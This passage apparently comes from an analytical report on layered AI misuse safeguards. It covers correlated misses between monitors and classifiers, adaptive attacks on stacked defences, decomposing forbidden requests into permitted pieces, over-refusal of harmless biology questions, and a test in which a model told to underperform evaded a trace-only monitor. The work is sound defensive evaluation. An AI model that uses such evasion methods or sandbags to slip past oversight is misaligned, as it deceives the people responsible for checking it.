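Many safeguards are language models, which learn from much of the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. The study tested forecasting rather than monitoring, but if all three companies' training data cover a subject badly, their monitors could share a blind spot.

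Layers built on unrelated models still share errors, though fewer than layers built on related ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Upgrading two monitors to the best models available may therefore make each one more accurate but reduce the benefit of having two.

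Layers also fail together when they all lack the same information. If a user asked for one distance from City 50337 last week under another name, neither today's trace nor today's answer includes that request. A third classifier that reads the same conversation would lack it too.

The failure of one layer sometimes weakens the next. For example, a dishonest applicant who gets into a trusted access programme also faces looser filters. If the programme in the invented example switches off the output filter for vetted users, only the trace monitor remains, and the joint miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. Fine-tuning can likewise remove several of a model's built-in protections at once.

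Even layers with nothing in common can have correlated misses, because some cases are hard for all of them. Imagine two safeguards that each miss 10% of written derivations and 90% of answers that users assemble themselves. If the two kinds of case are equally common, each safeguard misses half of all cases, and multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 25%. The true rate is

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.41

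or 41%, although the safeguards fail independently within each kind of case. A developer that multiplies average miss rates will make this mistake whenever attackers have an easier route to choose.

One unusual phrasing might also cause several layers to fail at once. For instance, if a request uses private abbreviations, the model's refusal training, the input filter and the trace monitor may all misinterpret it. This seems likely, but the one direct test described below found no sign of it.

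### What happens in real stacks

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same cases. It used a test set of 1,119 proposed actions, such as commands that would delete data, of which 560 should be blocked. One safeguard was AgentTrust's set of 174 fixed rules, which match patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges.

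Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

ln J / ln g

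where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. In the invented example, g is 10%. If the three layers miss 0.1% together, the formula gives three layers, and if they miss 5%, it gives 1.3. Yang's two judges were also worth 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge were worth 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

The rules presumably helped because they use no language model and so make different mistakes. But they missed 53% of a separate collection of actions about cloud services and similar systems, which they weren't written for. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that avoid them. Yang claims only that the test found no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than proving independence.

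In the same data, coded or indirect commands got past both judges in a pair less often than other harmful actions did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that odd phrasing confuses all judges at once, because at most three of these commands got past any pair.

A layer's accuracy by itself was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught none of the harmful actions that got past any trio of judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions by itself, but caught two or three that got past each trio. These figures count an action as missed if a layer only sent it for human review. A developer choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the cases that the existing stack misses.

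Layers are also less likely to fail together when they examine different material. In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of an activation probe and a text classifier on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. The probe was trained on the same kind of examples as the text classifiers, so the difference probably arose because it read the model's activations rather than the text.

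OpenAI tries to keep its safeguards from making the same mistakes. It trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains the classifiers separately, in order to "decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but it can't remove every shared gap. If the company's threat scenarios leave out a danger, the training data for both the refusals and the classifiers may lack examples of it.

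The results are less encouraging when someone attacks the layers deliberately. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and attacked them with a program that adapted its prompts to each defence. One safeguard, a separate guard model, provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another kind of automated attack got past it 19% of the time. A filter that looks for improbable text caught every prompt with a meaningless string attached but none of the fluent ones.

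The researchers then removed the guard model and attacked the other six layers together. They had predicted a success rate of 47%, based on the requests that had beaten every layer separately, but the actual rate was 57%. Adding five layers to the best of the six lowered the success rate from 65% to 57%.

Much of the overlap in the layers' failures arose because some harmful behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation between pairs of layers on Vicuna, but only 34% on a model with stronger safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite a test in which McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

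Fixed tests and deliberate attacks give different results, and a developer protecting dangerous knowledge should plan for the attacks. Adding a different kind of layer is still worthwhile, but multiplying the layers' separate miss rates underestimates how often all of them will miss.

### Where the evidence appears

How much each layer adds also depends on the route to restricted knowledge. The table shows which evidence reaches each safeguard on each of the four routes.

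| Route | Trace monitoring | Output filter | Stateful monitor | Tool restrictions | Access controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered hints | Seldom: the model made the inference during training | Yes, if the answer gives the fact away; often needs the question too | Little: one question can be enough | No: the model uses no tool | Only who is asking |
| Written derivation | Usually: the steps are in the trace | Only the conclusion | Little, if it all happens in one request | No, unless the model looks up some of the facts | Only who is asking |
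| Lookup | Partly: the reason for the search, but not always the page | Yes, if the answer repeats the restricted fact | Partly, if the searches span several requests | Yes: the source requested and, with screening, its contents | Who is asking, which can determine what the search may open |
| Assembly by the user | No: each trace concerns one piece | No: each answer is permitted | Yes, if it can link the requests | Only the piece requested | Who holds the account, but not who pools the answers |

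A developer should count the layers that cover each route separately. A system with all five safeguards has at most one or two that can detect an answer assembled by the user, and none if the requests come from accounts that nobody can link. Improving the trace monitor would lower the system's average miss rate if most test cases were written derivations, but it wouldn't help detect answers assembled by the user.

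Access controls reduce the number of people who can attempt a reconstruction, but unlike the other layers, they can't detect an attempt. Because they screen people rather than text, their errors should be fairly independent of a filter's, unless passing the access check also turns the filter off.

### One question, two routes

Suppose the navigation company runs two assistants. The first has never seen the confidential list, but its instructions include a few distances from City 50337. The company fine-tuned the second on thousands of such distances. A freight firm with a valid account asks each for a typical dish in City 50337, and both are about to answer "boeuf bourguignon".

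The first assistant compares the distances in its trace, narrows the location to western Europe and settles on Paris. Access control has already let the firm in, and the tool restrictions don't apply because the assistant runs no searches. The trace monitor flags the reasoning as it narrows the location to a city, and the system blocks the answer. If the monitor had missed this, an exchange classifier might still have connected the dish with the code number. Using invented miss rates of 20% for the monitor and 10% for the filter, both would miss 2% of such cases if their errors were independent.

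The second assistant's trace covers only whether the firm wants a main course or a dessert, so the trace monitor correctly finds nothing suspicious. The only layer that can stop the answer is an exchange classifier with information about the confidential pairing. If that classifier misses 10% of these cases, so does the whole system.

The trace monitor's 20% miss rate is an average over all routes and isn't useful for judging the second assistant, where the rate is close to 100%. The company would do better to keep the distances out of the training data or add another layer that checks the question and answer together, preferably one that works differently from the classifier.

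### Cheap checks first

Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters put a cheap check before an expensive one, but the two don't back each other up, because both have to flag a case before the system blocks it. If a cheap check misses 2% of harmful cases and an expensive one misses 5%, and the errors are independent, together they miss

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069

or 6.9%, which is worse than the expensive check alone. Correlated misses are harmless here and even help a little. If every case that the cheap check misses would also have got past the expensive one, the total is only 5%. Even then, any real backup has to come from a separate layer that can block by itself.

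The order of layers also affects what each one receives. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, one safeguard added instructions to the prompt and another altered its characters, which changed how the model processed the request. The full stack refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that none of its layers had refused alone. The researchers regard the same layers in a different order as a different system, so developers need to test the order they will use. Developers should also pass blocked requests to the stateful monitor, which may otherwise miss the clearest signs of what a user wants.

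### Blocking now or reviewing later

A flag protects restricted knowledge only if the system acts on it in time. In Yang's study, the judges could send an action to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If sending an action for review counts as catching it, that judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was the best judge. If it doesn't, the judge missed 9.8% and was unremarkable. Switching between these two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions. For a real system, the right count depends on whether there is a reviewer and whether the action waits for the reviewer's decision.

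Later review is more useful when someone needs many answers. OpenAI says that in biology it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through. That takes 200 attempts on average, of which 190 fail. If the attempts are linked to one account, reviewers have plenty of chances to notice it and close it.

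An attacker needs only one answer to learn the name of City 50337. At the same rate, this takes 20 attempts on average, and a review the next morning comes too late to keep the name secret. A company protecting single facts, such as a patient's diagnosis, should therefore hold suspicious answers until the check is complete, even though some honest users will have to wait. For a long laboratory procedure, blocking and later review are both worth having.

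### What to tell a blocked user

Telling users which layer blocked them weakens the stack. Suppose that three text filters independently let through 20%, 10% and 5% of attempts. Someone who learns only that the system refused has to find a wording that gets past all three at once, which takes an average of

1 / 0.001 = 1,000

attempts. If each refusal names the filter responsible, they can deal with the filters one at a time, in about 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 attempts. This assumes that a wording that gets past one filter keeps doing so while they work on the next, which is often untrue. Even so, naming the filter can turn one very hard problem into three much easier ones.

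OpenAI's own testing supports this. It gave four private testing organisations a version of Astra that reported blocking decisions at different stages, and says this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which is a good sign for Astra's safeguards. However, a public service has no reason to report these blocking decisions to attackers.

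The company can still tell the freight firm that it withheld an answer. It can share the record of which layer acted only with its own staff, who need it to correct mistakes, and with trusted testers.

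## How is the combination tested, and what does it cost?

Because layers can fail together, a developer has to test the whole stack as it will be deployed. The tests need to measure how hard the stack is to break, how much an attacker gains by breaking it, and how much the protection burdens everyone else.

### How hard the stack is to break

The number of hours testers spend before a failure is easy to understand but hard to compare, because the same test can give very different figures. When Anthropic paid people to attack its final filter system, one tester found a serious failure after 30 hours, and all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. Counting only the successful tester's hours makes the system look weaker than most testers found it, but counting everyone's hours treats a beginner's hour the same as an expert's.

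The effort spent on automated attacks can be measured in computing time. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single A100 chip for almost 23 years. That includes the computing for Astra but not for the models attacking it. The attacking side could read Astra's reasoning traces and OpenAI's internal safety policies, which ordinary users can't. The testing found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. A large effort shows that the developer searched hard for failures, but it is weak evidence of how strong the safeguards are unless the developer also reports how many failures it found.

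None of Anthropic's testers found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight forbidden questions, but the true failure rate per query may not be zero. By a common rule of thumb, zero failures in n independent attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as 3/n, which is about one in 66,000 for the 198,000 queries in this test. The uncertainty is larger than that, because a tester may spend hundreds of queries refining one idea, and those aren't independent attempts.

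The rate also measures how hard an attack is to find, not how often it works once found. Someone who buys a working jailbreak may get an answer every time until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

OpenAI has another test that allows for persistence. It gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that the model withstands 100 attempts is

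0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a model that refuses 99% of attacks would still fail most of the time against someone willing to try 100 times.

### How much capability survives

Jailbreaks can impair the model, as Cunningham and colleagues found when two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Dividing 49 by 74.2 suggests that the first attack left two-thirds of the model's ability. But each question had four options, so random guessing scores 25%. After subtracting that, the share left is

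(49 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) = 0.49

or about half. The second attack left only 15%.

OpenAI asks outside testers to look for jailbreaks that give access to forbidden material without severely degrading the model. It first measures how much more of that material a jailbreak makes available, and then how much capability the model loses. This order is sensible because a jailbreak that gives no new access doesn't need a second test. Any set of test questions is only a proxy for capability, though, because a jailbroken model might still answer multiple-choice science questions correctly while making serious mistakes in a long laboratory procedure.

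### Delay and computing cost

Averages can hide how unevenly a defence affects users. Anthropic's final system adds about 1% to the computing needed, partly because only about 5.5% of traffic goes to the larger classifier. If this second check took two seconds, the average delay across all traffic would be 0.11 seconds, which nobody would notice. But a chemist whose every question triggered the check would wait two seconds each time. Developers should therefore report delays for the users they check most, as well as the average for all users.

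Reading traces and actions takes more compute than running a small probe. OpenAI says misalignment monitoring for Astra uses a significant amount of compute. That amount presumably grows as people give the model longer jobs.

### What BioTIER found

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures refusals of both dangerous and harmless requests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe its 542 questions, which 15 specialists wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks. Of these, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern dual-use research that the team would open to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many come close to dangerous subjects.

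| Model with its safeguards | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

If SecureBio used the published number of questions, Astra refused about 66 more dangerous requests than Sol and about five more harmless ones. Ordinary users, however, ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. If 100 of a million biology questions were dangerous, at the same rates Astra would refuse 17 more dangerous questions than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. Most real questions are easier to recognise as harmless than SecureBio's, so the actual number of extra harmless questions refused is presumably much lower.

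OpenAI's own tests of the model without its filters show the same trade-off. On severe biology requests, the safety score rose from 0.943 for Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while the share of harmless requests not refused fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests in May 2026 and 73.5% in July, while its refusals of harmless ones hardly changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the strictest models mostly make mistakes on questions at the edge of a dangerous subject. Defining that edge more clearly might reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. Astra also has room to improve, since SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk requests.

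A request blocked by the provider's filter counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, vote on whether the answer contains the substance of what the user asked for. In the study of 52 models, all three agreed on about 96% of the answers they judged. If they disagreed as rarely about Astra's answers, reversing every disputed verdict would change its score by at most about four points, much less than its lead over Sol. This estimate doesn't account for answers that all three may have misjudged.

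BioTIER counts an answer as a refusal if it gives general or neighbouring information instead of the requested detail. This matters for reconstruction because someone assembling restricted knowledge from pieces may want that neighbouring information. BioTIER also asks each question in a fresh conversation, without tools, jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so it can't detect decomposition or lookup. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct either.

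A single refusal rate can hide serious gaps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused 62.9% of requests in the catastrophic group and 67.3% in the dual-use group. It therefore refused requests for knowledge that some scientists should have slightly more often than requests for knowledge that hardly anyone should have. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every question on one unnamed dangerous theme. That theme also accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that the four strictest models made on dangerous requests. Layering several companies' models would therefore probably not close this gap.

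Scores also go out of date. Marshall and colleagues retested four models after a few weeks. Gemini's refusals had risen by 28 points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed the same.

Even a defence with a perfect score would protect only one company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months. The stricter models still matter when the permissive ones give wrong or vague answers, which this test doesn't measure.

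### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a service handles ten million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its final system. That makes 5,000 flags a day. Suppose also that 100 of the exchanges are harmful and the filter flags 90 of those. Its miss rate is only 10%, but the share of flags that are correct is

90 / 5,000 = 1.8%

The other 4,910 flags fall on honest users. The filter wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, but there are so many harmless exchanges that these false flags outnumber the real cases by more than fifty to one.

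If a human reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing a day's flags takes 417 hours, or a full day's work for about 52 people. A second automated check can reduce this. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones, about 86 correct flags and 49 wrong ones remain, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining flags are correct. The number of missed harmful exchanges rises from 10 to about 14.

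Benchmarks make monitors look better than this because often half of their cases are harmful. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. Suppose a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate catches 95% of harmful conversations. If harmful and harmless conversations were equally common, about nine alarms in ten would be correct. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, as in the example above, about one alarm in 10,500 would be correct. Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on how common harm is by reporting the share of harmful conversations a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

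A developer must still estimate how common harm is before it can work out how many flags will be right. This is especially hard for reconstruction, because when a user assembles the answer from permitted pieces, the service may never record a harmful exchange to count.

### From a threat to a decision

A developer can't tell from any of these figures whether its safeguards are good enough to release a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that the developer first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The developer should then list the safeguards, gather evidence about them, plan regular retests and decide whether all this is sufficient. The document also recommends that outside organisations collect some of the evidence or assess it. The shifts in BioTIER's scores are a good reason to retest regularly.

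A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for an imaginary developer:

1. Experts choose a harm and a way it could happen. The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.
2. They write a set of harmful requests that represents the help this person would need.
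3. Testers try to get the requests answered. Graders score each response from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model gives. This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they fulfilled after each hour spent evading the safeguards.
4. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost. A separate team estimates it by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts.
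5. An *uplift model* combines these times with expert estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. It compares the resulting risk with the risk if the assistant didn't exist.
6. The developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below a limit it has set. It keeps testing afterwards, and it repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the risk passes the limit.

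An invented calculation shows how the uplift model works. Suppose that 1,000 people would attempt some attack, of whom 100 would persist for a year and 900 for a month. Without the assistant, each of the patient ones has a one in 10,000 chance of success and the others have none, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. With an unguarded assistant, the chances rise to one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, which gives

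100 / 1,000 + 900 / 10,000 = 0.19

The assistant has added 0.18 to the expected number. If evading the safeguards takes three weeks, the 900 run out of time and fail, while the patient 100 are barely affected. The expected number falls to about 0.10, so the safeguards remove half of the added risk by discouraging people who would have given up early.

The argument is only as reliable as its estimates, and nobody can observe how long a would-be attacker would persist. Readers can still see which estimate matters most, and critics can change one number and see how the result changes. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one of several possible approaches.

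### Where reconstruction breaks the argument

The weak point is the third step, where graders score each response separately. Testers may send whatever they like, so they can split a forbidden request into permissible pieces. Suppose the forbidden request is to name City 50337, and a tester asks for its distances from Santiago, Sydney and Tokyo. Each response would probably score close to 0, because none names the city or does much to identify it alone. The tester can use the three distances together to find the city on a globe and see that it is Paris, but the curve would show hardly any progress.

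The fourth step then makes the error worse. Permissible questions don't lead to bans, so the added time doesn't apply to someone who asks only those. If collecting the pieces takes two days instead of three weeks, the 900 impatient people in the example have most of their month left, and the added risk returns to nearly 0.18. The developer could repair this step by grading what the tester can work out at the end from everything the assistant supplied.

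A developer that filtered its training data might prefer an *inability* safety case, which argues that the model is too incapable to be dangerous even without safeguards. Reconstruction is a problem for this argument too, because a model that scores low on a closed-book test might still be able to find the knowledge in a document or derive it with more time.

The score may also understate what the model knows. On 60 questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63.3%, but the figure rises to 90% if every refusal or partly withheld answer counts as correct. OpenAI reports both figures because a refusal isn't evidence of ignorance. A model might also fail deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a trace-only monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures,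 compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would do the same unprompted. Clymer and colleagues explicitly claim in their safety case that the model behaves in testing as it will in use, and trace monitoring can't reliably establish that for Astra.

### Why a jailbreak test isn't enough

In an ordinary jailbreak test, testers disguise a request that the model should refuse and check whether the response contains forbidden material. OpenAI has a fixed set of such attacks, which it generated to defeat earlier models. Astra resists this kind of attack much better than Sol. Without its production filters, Astra withstood 97.3% of the attacks on high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for Sol.

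But the test is designed for a model that already has the answer and an attacker who needs a trick to get it out. In reconstruction, the model may not have the answer until a search tool finds the last piece. The user may never ask for anything forbidden, and there may be nothing to block in any single response. A model can pass a jailbreak test because it lacks the answer, then produce it once connected to a search tool. Measuring how much capability the model loses doesn't help either, because plain questions about distances don't impair it.

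### A test that would measure it

A proper test needs harmless facts that the model can't have learned. The navigation company could give new random codes to several hundred cities after the model's training ends. Several hundred are better than one because repeated attempts to identify the same city wouldn't be independent. Without clues, the model should do no better than it would by guessing famous cities. A second copy trained on the full list should answer correctly, which would confirm that the questions can detect the knowledge when it is there.

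The testers would then open one route at a time:

| Route | What the testers provide | What counts as reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered hints | Fine-tuning on thousands of distances, but never the names | The answer identifies the city, with no derivation in the trace |
| Written derivation | A few distances in the model's instructions | The answer identifies the city after written reasoning |
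| Lookup | An invoice with the code and the name, somewhere in the company's files | The answer identifies the city after a search |
| Assembly by the user | A tool that gives one distance per conversation | A separate program identifies the city from several users' answers |

An answer should count if it gives the city away, even without naming it. The typical dish is enough.

For each route, the testers would first switch off every safeguard to check that the route works. They would then switch on all five kinds (trace monitoring, an output filter, a stateful monitor, tool restrictions and access controls), and then switch off each one in turn while leaving the other four on. That makes seven set-ups for each of the four routes and for the version with no clues, or 35 conditions. The testers would need about 600 attempts per condition, or 21,000 in total, to have a good chance of noticing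 if removing a safeguard raised the miss rate from 2% to 5%.

Removing one safeguard at a time can mislead when two catch the same cases. If the trace monitor and the output filter both stop a derivation, removing only one changes nothing, so neither could seem necessary. The testers should therefore also remove safeguards in pairs. Some attackers should know how the safeguards work and adapt to them. Every test condition should also include honest freight firms asking similar questions, so that the test measures wrong refusals and delays as well as protection.

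Identifying a city is much easier than deriving a laboratory procedure, so even a good result would show only which safeguards work on which routes, not how dangerous a model is. Pramod and colleagues also warn that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, because real attackers can be more inventive than the people who write benchmarks.

Several researchers have run parts of this test. Treutlein and colleagues opened the route through scattered hints, and O'Brien and colleagues approximated lookup by supplying documents. Sun and colleagues and Pramod and colleagues tested monitors against decomposition. None of these experiments opens all four routes or removes the layers of a deployed system one by one. It is unclear whether anyone has done so, because a company could run the test without publishing it. An outside group would need a developer's help to switch the safeguards off.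 Such access is possible, since OpenAI has given SecureBio versions of Astra with its safeguards and versions without its refusals.
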